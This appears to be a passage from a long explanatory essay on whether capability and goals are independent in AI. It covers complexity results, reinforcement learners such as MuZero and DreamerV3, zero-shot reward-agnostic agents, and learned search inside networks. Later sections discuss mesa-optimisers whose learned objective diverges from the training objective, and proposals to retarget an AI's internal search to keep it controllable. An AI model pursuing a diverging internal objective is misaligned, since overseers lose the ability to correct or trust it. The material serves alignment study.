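Translating a problem into clauses can cancel the gain, however, when its difficulty depends on something other than checking time. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems on networks of n points where the chosen points must be connected, such as picking relay stations that form a single network. A natural way to write "connected" in clauses uses about n log n variables. The new exponent is then roughly n × √log n × log log n, which is more than n, so a solver using the advance would accept the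 problem but take longer than trying every set of points.

### P versus NP and its algebraic cousin

The new algorithms are still far from running in polynomial time, so none of this settles whether P equals NP. On 3 December 2026 Fortnow described P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes the two classes differ, but does not expect a proof in his lifetime, by a human or a machine.

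In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, William Gasarch gives two reasons for thinking that P and NP differ: many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for SAT, and such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. He finds the second reason more convincing. The first became weaker in October, when a subexponential algorithm turned out to exist even though many people had failed to find one.

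After the disproof, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent. He raised it to 96 per cent when both companies proved a related conjecture on 23 November, Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that the algebraic classes VP and VNP are different (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

Valiant's conjecture concerns how many operations it takes to calculate a formula using only addition and multiplication. The determinant of a two-by-two table of numbers is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of an enormous number of products. The determinant has a shortcut, but the new proofs show that the permanent has none of polynomial size. The proofs, which the companies also checked in Lean, do not settle P versus NP. A program that looks for one good schedule doesn't have to calculate a sum over all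 schedules, and it can use operations other than addition and multiplication. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic says in its paper that the work resolves only the algebraic question.

An answer to P versus NP might not matter much to someone building an optimiser. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP but the algorithm could be too slow to use, or P could differ from NP while solvers and neural networks still work well on the problems people care about.

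### Linear objectives: a class with a fast general solver

Some restricted classes of objectives already have a solver that is both general and fast. Suppose a factory makes x crates of paperclips and y crates of staples. Each crate takes one hour of machine time, and the factory has 100 hours. A crate of paperclips uses 2 kilograms of steel and a crate of staples 1 kilogram, and the factory has 160 kilograms. The limits are therefore

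x + y ≤ 100 and 2x + y ≤ 160,

and neither x nor y can be negative. The possible plans form a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (80, 0), (60, 40) and (0, 100).

An objective is linear if it adds up fixed amounts for each unit, such as 3 euros per crate of paperclips and 2 per crate of staples. For any such objective, at least one corner is a best plan. The corner (80, 0) makes the most paperclips, (0, 100) makes the most staples, and (60, 40) earns the most money, at 260 euros. Adding the two limits gives 3x + 2y ≤ 260, which proves that no plan can earn more. Problems of this kind are called linear programs, and their limits can always be combined to prove that no plan beats the best one.

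The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to neighbouring corner as long as the score improves. It works well in practice, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which it visits an exponential number of corners. Leonid Khachiyan found a polynomial-time method in 1979, but the number of arithmetic steps it takes depends on how many digits the numbers have. In November 2026 OpenAI released a method without that dependence, known as a strongly polynomial algorithm. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts describes finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in her field.

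A linear programming solver accepts any linear objective and handles all of them efficiently, but it cannot accept most other goals. It also cannot require whole-number answers, so its solution might have the mechanic repair half a bus. Requiring whole numbers makes the problem NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem in NP.

### A tour of Sweden

Linear programming can also help with problems outside its own class. A solver drops some of the rules, such as the requirement that a route use each road entirely or not at all, and finds the best result under the rest. The true answer must obey every rule, so it cannot be better than this result. Mathematicians used such bounds to find the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden.

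Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 855,597 units on 18 March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units, or less than 0.01 per cent, too long. On 20 May 2004 the lower bound reached 855,597, which proved that his tour was the shortest. The whole computation would have taken a single computer about 85 years.

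A delivery company could have used the tour on the day Helsgaun found it. It took another 14 months to prove that no shorter tour exists. The method of raising a threshold also finds an answer first and then proves that it is the best. Each run that finds a solution improves the answer, and the last run, which finds none, proves that no better answer exists. An agent that only needs a good answer can stop before that run finishes.

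Good answers are not always easy to find, though. For cities on a flat map, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell each found polynomial-time algorithms in the 1990s that are guaranteed to come within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour's length. By contrast, suppose the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible, and each clause has three different variables. Setting the variables by coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average, because a clause fails only when all three of its parts are false. Johan Håstad proved that if P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee noticeably more, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied.

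### What hardness means for an agent with a goal

All of these limits concern the worst case. If P differs from NP, every fast algorithm for SAT fails on some formulas, but those might be formulas that nobody ever needs to solve. The simplex method was useful for decades despite Klee and Minty's examples. But solvers that succeed on chip designs may fail on other goals, and cryptographers design problems to be hard in almost every case.

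A solver built only for finding short round trips faces the same limits, so they don't count against generality in particular. General solvers do have practical disadvantages that could be large, such as clumsy translations of problems into the solver's format and the lack of tricks designed for one problem.

Like the difficulty of SHA-512, these limits apply equally to agents that want the goal themselves and agents hired to pursue it, so they are compatible with the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. But goals differ in how much an agent loses by accepting a solution that is slightly worse than the best. A factory whose schedule is 1 per cent worse than the best still makes 99 per cent as many paperclips, but a combination won't open a safe if even one of its 20 settings is wrong.

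## Reinforcement learners: changing the reward before and after training

A reinforcement learner finds out how the world works by acting, whereas a SAT solver needs someone to write this down. Training adjusts the learner's policy to raise its total reward. Designers can change the goal by choosing a different reward before training, which tests orthogonality in design, or by giving a finished agent a new reward, which tests orthogonality at run time. One training program has learned more than 150 tasks from their rewards, though it does far better at some than at others. Redirecting a finished agent is harder. Some can now take on a new reward within seconds, but they usually score lower than an agent trained for that reward alone.

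### One program and 150 tasks

MuZero, a program from DeepMind, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without access to their rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three neural networks. The first turns what the agent sees, such as the screen of a game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward from a hidden state and a possible action. The third estimates, from a hidden state, which actions are promising and how much reward will follow in the long run.

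Before each move, MuZero uses these predictions to explore possible futures. It follows a promising series of actions until it reaches a situation it has not yet examined, estimates the value of that situation, and uses the estimate to revise the scores of the actions that led there. It repeats this 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari, then tends to play the action it explored most. During training, the networks learn to predict the search's choices and the rewards that followed. As their predictions improve, so does the search, which gives the networks better examples to learn from.

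MuZero played chess, shogi and Go as well as AlphaZero, an earlier superhuman program that had the rules built in. Its median score on the Atari games was about 20 times that of human testers, with both scores measured from the level of random play. It also played Atari well with almost no search, which suggests that the policy had learned much of what planning provides during training.

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested a single algorithm, DreamerV3, more widely. It learned over 150 tasks in eight collections, including Atari, 3D mazes, robot control and Minecraft. Its learning settings stayed the same throughout, apart from practical choices such as network size and how often it trained on each piece of experience.

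DreamerV3 has a world model, a critic and an actor. The world model compresses what the agent sees and predicts what will follow each action, including the reward. The actor trains on imagined episodes of about 15 steps, which the world model generates, and the critic estimates the reward that would come after those steps. In the real task, the actor chooses actions without looking ahead, so all the planning happens during training.

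Engineers usually have to adjust the settings for each task when rewards differ greatly in size. DreamerV3 avoids this by predicting rewards on a roughly logarithmic scale, where 20 points become about 3 and a million points about 14. It also rescales large reward totals so that most lie between 0 and 1 before the actor learns from them.

With these techniques, DreamerV3 beat or matched specialised methods in most of the collections. On Atari it outperformed MuZero overall with a fraction of the computing power. But each task still needed its own agent with its own training run, and the results varied widely between games. Hafner and colleagues give these scores for MuZero and DreamerV3 after the same amount of play:

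| Game | Random play | Human player | MuZero | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 2 | 30 | 799 | 384 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 17,087 | 41,888 |
| Freeway | 0 | 30 | 0 | 34 |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 0 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −30,000 | −29,965 |

In Pitfall, an untrained player rarely finds a treasure, so it has little to learn from. In Skiing, where the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the run, both programs scored worse than random play.

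These results are good evidence that one training procedure can produce capable agents for many different goals. They are weaker evidence about goals in general, because game designers choose scoring rules that people can learn from. A random sample of possible rewards would probably contain many more like those in Pitfall and Skiing.

### Rewarding the diamond or the path to it

Jessica Taylor, a critic of orthogonality, uses Minecraft to argue that reinforcement learning favours some goals over others. Taylor writes that an agent rewarded only for beating the game fails in practice, but one rewarded for exploring and collecting resources is much more likely to win. Winning is then no longer exactly what the reward measures. Adding rewards for intermediate steps is called reward shaping.

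DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a planned series of lessons. Collecting a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. Hafner and colleagues describe the rewards as sparse, but they also rewarded the steps leading to the diamond. The agent earned one point the first time in each episode that it obtained each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and gained 0.01 points for each heart it recovered.

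Every DreamerV3 agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps of training. At the end of training, only 0.4 per cent of episodes produced one, and the average score was 9.1 points. Three other algorithms trained with the same rewards averaged between 5.1 and 7.1 points and never found a diamond.

The intermediate rewards probably mattered. Suppose an untrained agent has a one in ten chance of reaching each item once it has the one before. It would obtain a log in about one episode in ten, but a diamond in only one in a trillion. A hundred million steps are enough for about 2,800 full-length episodes, so an agent rewarded for the diamond alone would almost certainly finish training without receiving any reward. This supports Taylor's point, though Hafner and colleagues do not report an experiment that rewards only the diamond.

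Rewarding only the final result can still work if an untrained agent sometimes succeeds by accident. In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no reward before the end of the game. This worked because it learned by playing against itself. One side usually wins at Go, even between two beginners, so the first games already provided useful feedback.

Taylor's suggestion that shaping changes the goal also holds for DreamerV3's rewards. Ignoring the rewards for health, suppose an agent can either stop safely with an iron pickaxe, for 11 points, or try a plan with a 90 per cent chance of a diamond and a 10 per cent chance of dying before it obtains anything. The risky plan is worth an average of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 points, so the agent should stop at the pickaxe, whereas an agent rewarded only for the diamond should take the risk.

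Shaping can also leave the goal unchanged. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that designers can do this by giving each state s a progress score Φ(s) and adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 by which the agent multiplies future rewards for each step it has to wait. Over a whole run, the progress scores cancel:

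Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀).

The extra reward therefore has the same total for every policy that starts in s₀, so the best policy stays the best. In a game with an end, the progress score of the final state has to be zero, so the last step takes away the extra reward the agent received for progress along the way.

But someone has to supply the progress scores. Any Minecraft player could do this for getting a diamond, whereas scoring progress on the safe with 20 settings requires knowing how the lock works. So an agent trained by trial and error can learn some goals much more easily than others, partly because its designers already know more about how to reach them.

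This counts against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis if agents can only be trained by rewarding them directly for their final goals. Such training might fail to produce an agent that wants diamonds for their own sake, while an agent that wants pickaxes and furnaces finds diamonds along the way. This does not count against Bostrom's thesis, and Taylor allows that another architecture might treat all goals alike.

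### What flexibility costs

A finished DreamerV3 agent has its goal built into its actor, much as a route index has its edge weights built in. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge argues that this design is sensible. A system with a separate planner is easy to redirect, but it has to plan again at every step. Amortising the planning takes far less computation, and the loss of flexibility hardly matters for an agent with one job or a few similar ones.

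An agent trained on one reward can also ignore information that does not affect that reward, but it cannot recover that information later. For instance, MuZero's hidden state need not contain enough information to redraw the screen. If the colour of the sky never affects the score, MuZero can discard it. An agent that had to be ready for any goal would need to keep track of the sky's colour and everything else a goal might depend on. Millidge adds that it would have to give up shortcuts that exploit the structure of one problem.

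There is good evidence that planning afresh for each reward is slow. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a simulated human body move according to a reward. A planner with access to a perfect simulator needed at least 30 minutes to choose 300 actions, or 10 seconds of movement. The trained agent took 12 seconds, including the time to process the new reward. The planner scored only 18 per cent higher.

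The evidence about knowledge is less favourable to Millidge. Besides predicting reward and value, DreamerV3's world model learns to reconstruct its input images, including details that do not affect the reward. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction or the reward and value predictions from shaping the model's internal representations. Performance depended mainly on the reconstruction. So learning about the world in general helped even agents with a single goal, perhaps because images provide much more feedback than occasional rewards.

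General knowledge also reduces the training needed to change an agent's goal. An operator could keep DreamerV3's world model, supply a new reward and retrain only the actor and critic on imagined experience. This would still be a new training run, but the agent would not have to relearn how the world works.

In 2025 Hafner and two colleagues took this separation further with Dreamer 4, which learned from recordings of human play to collect diamonds, without practising in the game. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that DreamerV3 finds diamonds only occasionally because its world model may lack long-term memory. It makes a smaller change, adding a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to DreamerV3.

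Millidge thinks that designers must trade efficiency for flexibility, and that how much efficiency they lose as flexibility increases will decide whether a few general systems or many specialised ones prevail. Millidge gives no measurements of this loss, and also assumes that an agent amortises its planning for one goal at a time.

### Scoring any reward with the same predictions

Zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to do the planning for every goal in advance. The agent first explores or studies an environment without any reward. When it is later given a reward, it has to act well without further training or planning.

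Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) point out in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that, with unlimited computation, an agent could easily be prepared for any reward by listing every possible reward to some level of precision and training a policy for each. With ten possible levels of reward in each room, three rooms require 1,000 policies and 100 rooms require 10¹⁰⁰. A practical method therefore has to reuse computation across rewards.

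Suppose that a robot can turn left or right, and will then move between a kitchen, a workshop and an office in some fixed way. The robot predicts how much time it will spend in each room, but counts later steps for less. The first step counts as 1, the next as 0.9, the one after that as 0.81, and so on, which adds up to 10. The expected discounted visits are:

| Action | Kitchen | Workshop | Office |
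|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 3 | 6 |

To score an action, the robot multiplies each number by the points it earns per step in that room, and adds up the results. This is called a dot product. It gives:

| Points in kitchen, workshop, office | Score of left | Score of right |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, −3, 2 | 3 | 4 |

Six predictions are enough to compare the two turns for any reward that depends on the rooms. As with Armstrong's oracle, the predictions stay the same and only the scoring changes.

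This method's weakness is that it holds the robot's later behaviour fixed. A robot that earned points in the kitchen would try to stay there, or hurry back whenever it left, so its true expected score could be higher than 7. To choose well for every reward, the robot needs separate predictions for many different ways of behaving.

### How a reward selects a policy

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, found a compact way to store these predictions, which they call forward-backward representations. Each policy has a label z, a vector of d numbers. The agent learns a function F, which takes a state s, an action a and a label z, and a function B, which takes a state s′. Both produce vectors of d numbers. In a version for rewards that depend only on states, training makes them satisfy, as nearly as possible,

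M(s, a, s′, z) = F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′).

The left side is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. The dot is a dot product, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that comes from s′. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes F as a summary of the agent's future and B as a summary of the routes that lead to a state.

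Training needs no reward, because the predictions only have to be consistent with each other. The discounted visits predicted from one moment should equal the current visit plus γ times the visits predicted from the next moment. The program picks a label at random, compares the two sides of this equation on recorded steps, and adjusts F and B to reduce the difference.

When an operator supplies a reward r, the agent does the following:

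1. It multiplies B(s) by r(s) for many states s from the training data and takes the average. The result is a vector z_R.
2. In every state, it takes the action a for which F(s, a, z_R) · z_R is highest.

The same vector therefore summarises the reward and selects the policy. To see why this works, write the expected total reward as the sum of visits times points:

Σ M(s, a, s′, z_R) r(s′) = F(s, a, z_R) · Σ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′) = F(s, a, z_R) · z_R.

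So the agent takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will follow the same rule afterwards. If the factorisation is exact, that assumption is correct, and no change of action in any state would improve the policy. Such a policy is optimal, by a standard result in reinforcement learning. Touati and Ollivier prove this for every bounded reward.

Many goals are easy to express in this form. To reach a state g, the agent uses B(g) as its label. The operator can make it avoid another state h on the way by subtracting a multiple of B(h), or send it to the nearer of two targets by adding their vectors. Touati and Ollivier tested such goals in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman, which the agent played from screen pixels. With enough dimensions, the agent reached single targets about as reliably as agents trained specifically for them. It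 also achieved the combined goals, which those agents could not take on after training.

### Rewards that get lost

The label has only d numbers, so it cannot contain every detail of a complicated reward. Suppose that the robot spends equal time in each room during training and uses just two numbers per room: (1, 0) for the kitchen, (½, ½) for the workshop and (0, 1) for the office. An operator now offers 1 point in the kitchen, −2 in the workshop and 1 in the office. The average in step 1 is

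⅓[(1, 0) − 2(½, ½) + (0, 1)] = (0, 0).

The robot therefore behaves as if there were no reward. The original predictions give 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 points for turning left and 1 − 6 + 6 = 1 point for turning right, so the robot could easily make the wrong choice.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. A robot whose joints can be at any angle has infinitely many such combinations. They also prove that with fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted total reward can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. An agent with a badly wrong total can still rank its actions correctly, but the example with three rooms shows that it can also rank them incorrectly.

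In practice, the method tends to lose fine detail first. Touati and Ollivier expected it to work better for rewards that change gradually across space, because a compressed model mostly keeps long-range patterns. With 25 dimensions, their agent often stopped right next to its goal in a maze. With about 100, it could navigate in Ms. Pacman despite the vast number of possible screens. So a modest number of dimensions can be enough for many useful rewards, though no finite number covers them all.

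Choosing which rewards to keep means choosing a prior over rewards. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) notes that researchers usually do not train these agents to maximise expected performance, because nobody knows which rewards people will later supply. It shows that researchers can do so by assuming a distribution of rewards, and that even an uninformative distribution leads to useful representations. Examples include "white noise", in which the reward in one state reveals nothing about the reward in another.

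This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no black-box search can beat chance when all goals are equally likely. Unlike such a search, a zero-shot agent sees the reward for many states before it acts and has already learned how to get from one state to another.

### Zero-shot agents against specialists

Touati and colleagues tested forward-backward agents on 13 simulated tasks. With good training data, the agents scored 85 per cent as high as agents trained on the same data for one reward each. The method does not solve exploration, so its results depend heavily on the data. For example, an agent whose training data do not include the inside of a building cannot follow a reward for being there.

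The human body that Tirinzoni and colleagues simulated is much harder to control. Its state consists of 358 numbers, and the agent must set 69 more at every step to keep it upright and moving. Methods that learn without guidance struggle with it because random movements mostly end in a fall. Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore added a term to the training that encourages the agent to move like the people in about 29 hours of motion recordings.

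They then gave the agent 45 different rewards for movements and postures. It averaged 61 per cent of the score of specialist agents, each trained from scratch for one reward, and a larger version of the model reached 72 per cent. Fifty people watched clips of the smaller model and the specialists, and judged that the two succeeded about equally often. They found the smaller model's movements more natural in 83 per cent of cases and the specialists' in 4 per cent. The specialists earned some of their extra points by moving in ways that observers would not have asked for.

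The recordings made the agent more capable, but also less neutral between goals. It did badly on movements unlike those in the recordings, especially movements on the ground. It also could not navigate a room or handle an object, because it received information only about its own body. It could not represent rewards for these activities, however well it had trained.

*BFM-Zero* (2025) applied the approach to a real robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid. Operators can give a single trained policy a movement to copy, a pose to reach or a reward to maximise. To make this work outside simulation, its designers varied the simulated physics during training and added reward shaping, so the agent needed some hand-chosen rewards to learn useful behaviour even though it was designed to accept any reward.

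Forward-backward training is also unstable because the predictions and the policy depend on each other, so both keep changing as the agent learns. Zheng and colleagues tested the method on a problem with three states and three actions, small enough for them to calculate the right answer exactly. After 100,000 training steps, the method had not reached that answer. Their remedy is to learn F and B only for the policy that collected the data, then choose the action that would be best if that policy were followed afterwards, as in the example with three rooms. This version converged on the same small problem within 40,000 steps.

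The simpler method gives up some optimality in theory, since a good plan may require changing several later actions too. In practice it scored higher than the original in eight of ten groups of tasks. The gains were uneven, as these average scores show:

| Tasks | Original forward-backward | Simpler version | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
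| Moving a single cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Arranging a scene | 6 | 8 | 19 |

Both versions are weakest on the last two groups, where a robot arm earns a reward only when an object is in the right place. Zheng and colleagues suspect that such rewards are difficult because they come from a single target, which leaves only one backward vector to guide the agent. One of the methods that did best on these tasks explicitly learns how far apart states are, but no method was best for every group.

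*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) still describes forward-backward representations and their close relatives as the state of the art in zero-shot reinforcement learning, because they perform well and need very little computation for a new reward. Other approaches combine a general world model with a planner, or train an agent on many randomly generated rewards. Together, these results weaken Millidge's argument but do not refute it. An agent can amortise its planning for a wide range of goals at once, but so far this usually lowers its score, and for some goals the drop is severe.

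### Why an agent with many goals needs a world model

Forward-backward agents store predictions about the world, though they do not simulate it step by step. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent can get from any state to any other, it always has at least two actions, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem also assumes that, for every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

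The agent's choices then reveal the probability P of each transition, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.07. For goals with up to 1,001 subgoals, it is at most about 0.02.

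The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose that a button opens a door with a probability of 30 per cent, which the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter asks the agent either to turn left and then get the door to open at most k times in ten presses, or to turn right and then get it to open more than k times in ten presses. If k is 2, the chance of more than two openings is 62 per cent, so a good agent turns right. If k is 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65 per cent, so it turns left. The switch between 2 and 3 shows that the probability is about 30 per cent. More presses give a more precise estimate, which is why the error shrinks as n grows.

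An experimenter can extract the whole world model in this way just by watching which actions the agent chooses. Richens and colleagues tried this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents broke the theorem's assumptions because they failed completely at some goals, but the estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

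The theorem does not apply to an agent that optimises only the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The theorem also does not apply to an agent with a single fixed reward, which is why AIQI can approach optimal behaviour without a world model. Even a good general agent may contain little information about rare events, because they seldom affect whether it succeeds.

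The proof does not cover partly visible environments, which include most real ones. It also does not show that an agent uses its knowledge to plan, because a policy could contain that knowledge in a form that determines its actions without any search. However, other researchers have found signs of planning inside some networks trained without a planner.

The theorem supports part of Millidge's argument, because a flexible agent does need knowledge that a specialist can do without. But it also suggests a limit to how much extra knowledge the agent needs. The proof requires success on only a small set of simple goals, and an agent that achieves those must already have learned the main workings of its environment. Adding a thousand more goals in the same environment need not require much more knowledge, although turning that knowledge into a plan can still be impossibly slow, as with SHA-512.

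## Search inside trained networks: can its target be swapped?

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can achieve many goals must have learned how its environment works. Such an agent need not use that knowledge to search for plans, but training might produce a network that does, and that stores its goal separately from the search. Anyone who located both parts could then replace the goal and keep the search, which would give a network trained for one purpose orthogonality at run time.

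Researchers have found trained networks that represent their own future steps, and changing those representations can change what the networks do. So far there are only weak signs that the same machinery can work for a goal the network never trained on.

### Networks that learn to optimise

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, count a system as an optimiser only if the search happens inside it and it explicitly represents its objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't qualify, because its designer did the searching.

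Training is an optimiser in this sense because it searches through possible settings of a network. If the resulting network also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". Its objective may differ from the one used in training. For example, if an agent is rewarded for reaching doors and every door in training is red, it may learn to look for doors or for red things. Its behaviour won't show which until it meets a blue door.

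Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training might favour networks that search. Suppose there are N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training can do P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The network can do x bits of its own in whatever situation it faces, but training has to spend f(x) bits to give it that ability. The total for each situation is

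(P − f(x))/N + x.

For example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be x². With two situations, the best choice is x = 1, which gives 500.5 bits per situation, compared with 500 without search, so learning to search is hardly worthwhile. With 40 situations, the best choice is x = 20, which gives 35 bits per situation, compared with 25 without search. The gain is larger because the optimisation done in training is divided among all the situations, while the network's own search applies in full to each one.

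Training also tends to favour compact solutions, and a method for finding paths through a long maze takes less space than a list of every turn. But other pressures work against search. Ready-made rules run faster than search, which is the usual advantage of amortisation. Training also improves a network in small steps, and a partly formed search procedure may not improve performance.

It is unclear what to look for. *Searching for Search* points out that there are many more kinds of search algorithm than the familiar examples suggest. A mesa-optimiser also need not be a general optimiser, because its single objective could be too entangled with its search for anyone to replace that objective.

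### Why a learned search might accept many goals

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that a learned search would probably accept many goals, even if the network only ever had one. He uses "general-purpose search" to mean a general optimiser whose candidates are plans.

His main reason is that good search methods break a problem into smaller ones. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner looks for routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco or Sacramento, and then from there to Seattle. Each part is a new search with a different destination. A single procedure that takes the destination as an input is more compact than a separate procedure for each destination, so training should favour it.

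Efficient search also needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look. If these only worked for one goal, a new goal would make the search useless. Wentworth replies that many heuristics depend on the environment more than on the goal. Someone with a crowded calendar should begin by finding a free slot, whether they are planning a holiday or a trip to the shops. There are also general ways to create heuristics, such as ignoring some of a problem's constraints and solving the easier version. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, so the straight-line distance is a rough guide to which way to go.

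Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that training does not select for inner search, found the point about heuristics persuasive. But he thought the argument from subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same connections repeatedly, not to transformers. Language models that write out their reasoning can now reuse connections in a similar way, because they run the same network again for each new word. Vendrov also rejected the argument from compactness, arguing that training favours networks with small weights, which do not necessarily have short descriptions.

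Even if Wentworth is right about subproblems, solving them only trains a network on the subgoals that its task requires. The network's search might accept any of those subgoals and still be unable to pursue a different kind of objective, just as a route planner that accepts any city as a destination can't design a quiet town.

### The proposal to retarget the search

In an earlier post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposed using such a search to control an AI. Engineers would find the AI's internal concept of what they want, such as the user's intention, then find the search process and make that concept its target. This assumes that the AI has a search process that can take a new target, and that its concepts resemble human ones. Wentworth expects engineers would have to repeat the operation during training, before an AI with the wrong target became dangerous.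 He accepts that they would still have to choose the right target, and does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

One commenter pointed out that no model can compare every plan, so most of its skill would lie in coming up with a few good ones. If that skill is specific to the old goal, changing how the model scores its plans will achieve little. The same difficulty weakens Armstrong's oracle argument.

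Another commenter illustrated this with Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for winning. If an engineer tells it to end up with as many pawns as possible, the search still runs, but the heuristics guide it towards winning instead. Its tables of solved endgames, like a route index, store the results of planning for one objective, so they are useless until someone recomputes them for the new goal.

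Wentworth answers that the search process would generate new heuristics for the new goal, or use ones that suit many goals. He would replace only the outermost goal, so that the search could still set its own subgoals. Whether this works depends on how much of a network's skill is specific to its goal, which probably varies. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful heuristic for any destination. In chess, knowing which endgames are won doesn't help if the new goal is to collect pawns.

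### Shard theory and the missing goal slot

Alexander Turner, Quintin Pope and other proponents of shard theory doubt that a trained network has one central goal to replace. In their view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, in the kind of situation where they were active, and doesn't simply make the network seek reward. An agent that repeatedly finds cheese in the top-right corner of a maze might acquire a tendency to go up and right, and another to approach cheese when it is near. Shard theorists call these tendencies shards. On this view, many shards, each active only in some contexts, together produce what looks like a single goal.

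Nora Belrose and Pope made a related argument in 2024 against the idea of a "goal slot", a place in the network that could hold any goal. They regard a goal as a description of how a system behaves, not as one of its components. They also argue that a slot would take a lot of resources, and that training on a fixed set of tasks does little to favour one.

Shard theory is compatible with planning, since several shards could use the same predictions. But it implies that editing any one part of a network should usually redirect the network's behaviour only partly, and only in some situations.

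### Moving the cheese in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the two destinations split. Using three distances in the maze, they could predict the network's choice 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to choose cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they allowed for path length. They concluded that it pursues several goals, depending on the context.

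About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of them, high values follow the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues replaced the contents of these 11 channels with values from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

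They then removed the cheese and set a single number in one channel to a high value, as if there were cheese at that spot. The network often went there. They measured this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move on the direct path to the chosen square. Across all squares in 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are averages per move rather than success rates. If every move had a probability of 0.647, the network would complete a ten-move path without a wrong move only about 1 per cent of the time.

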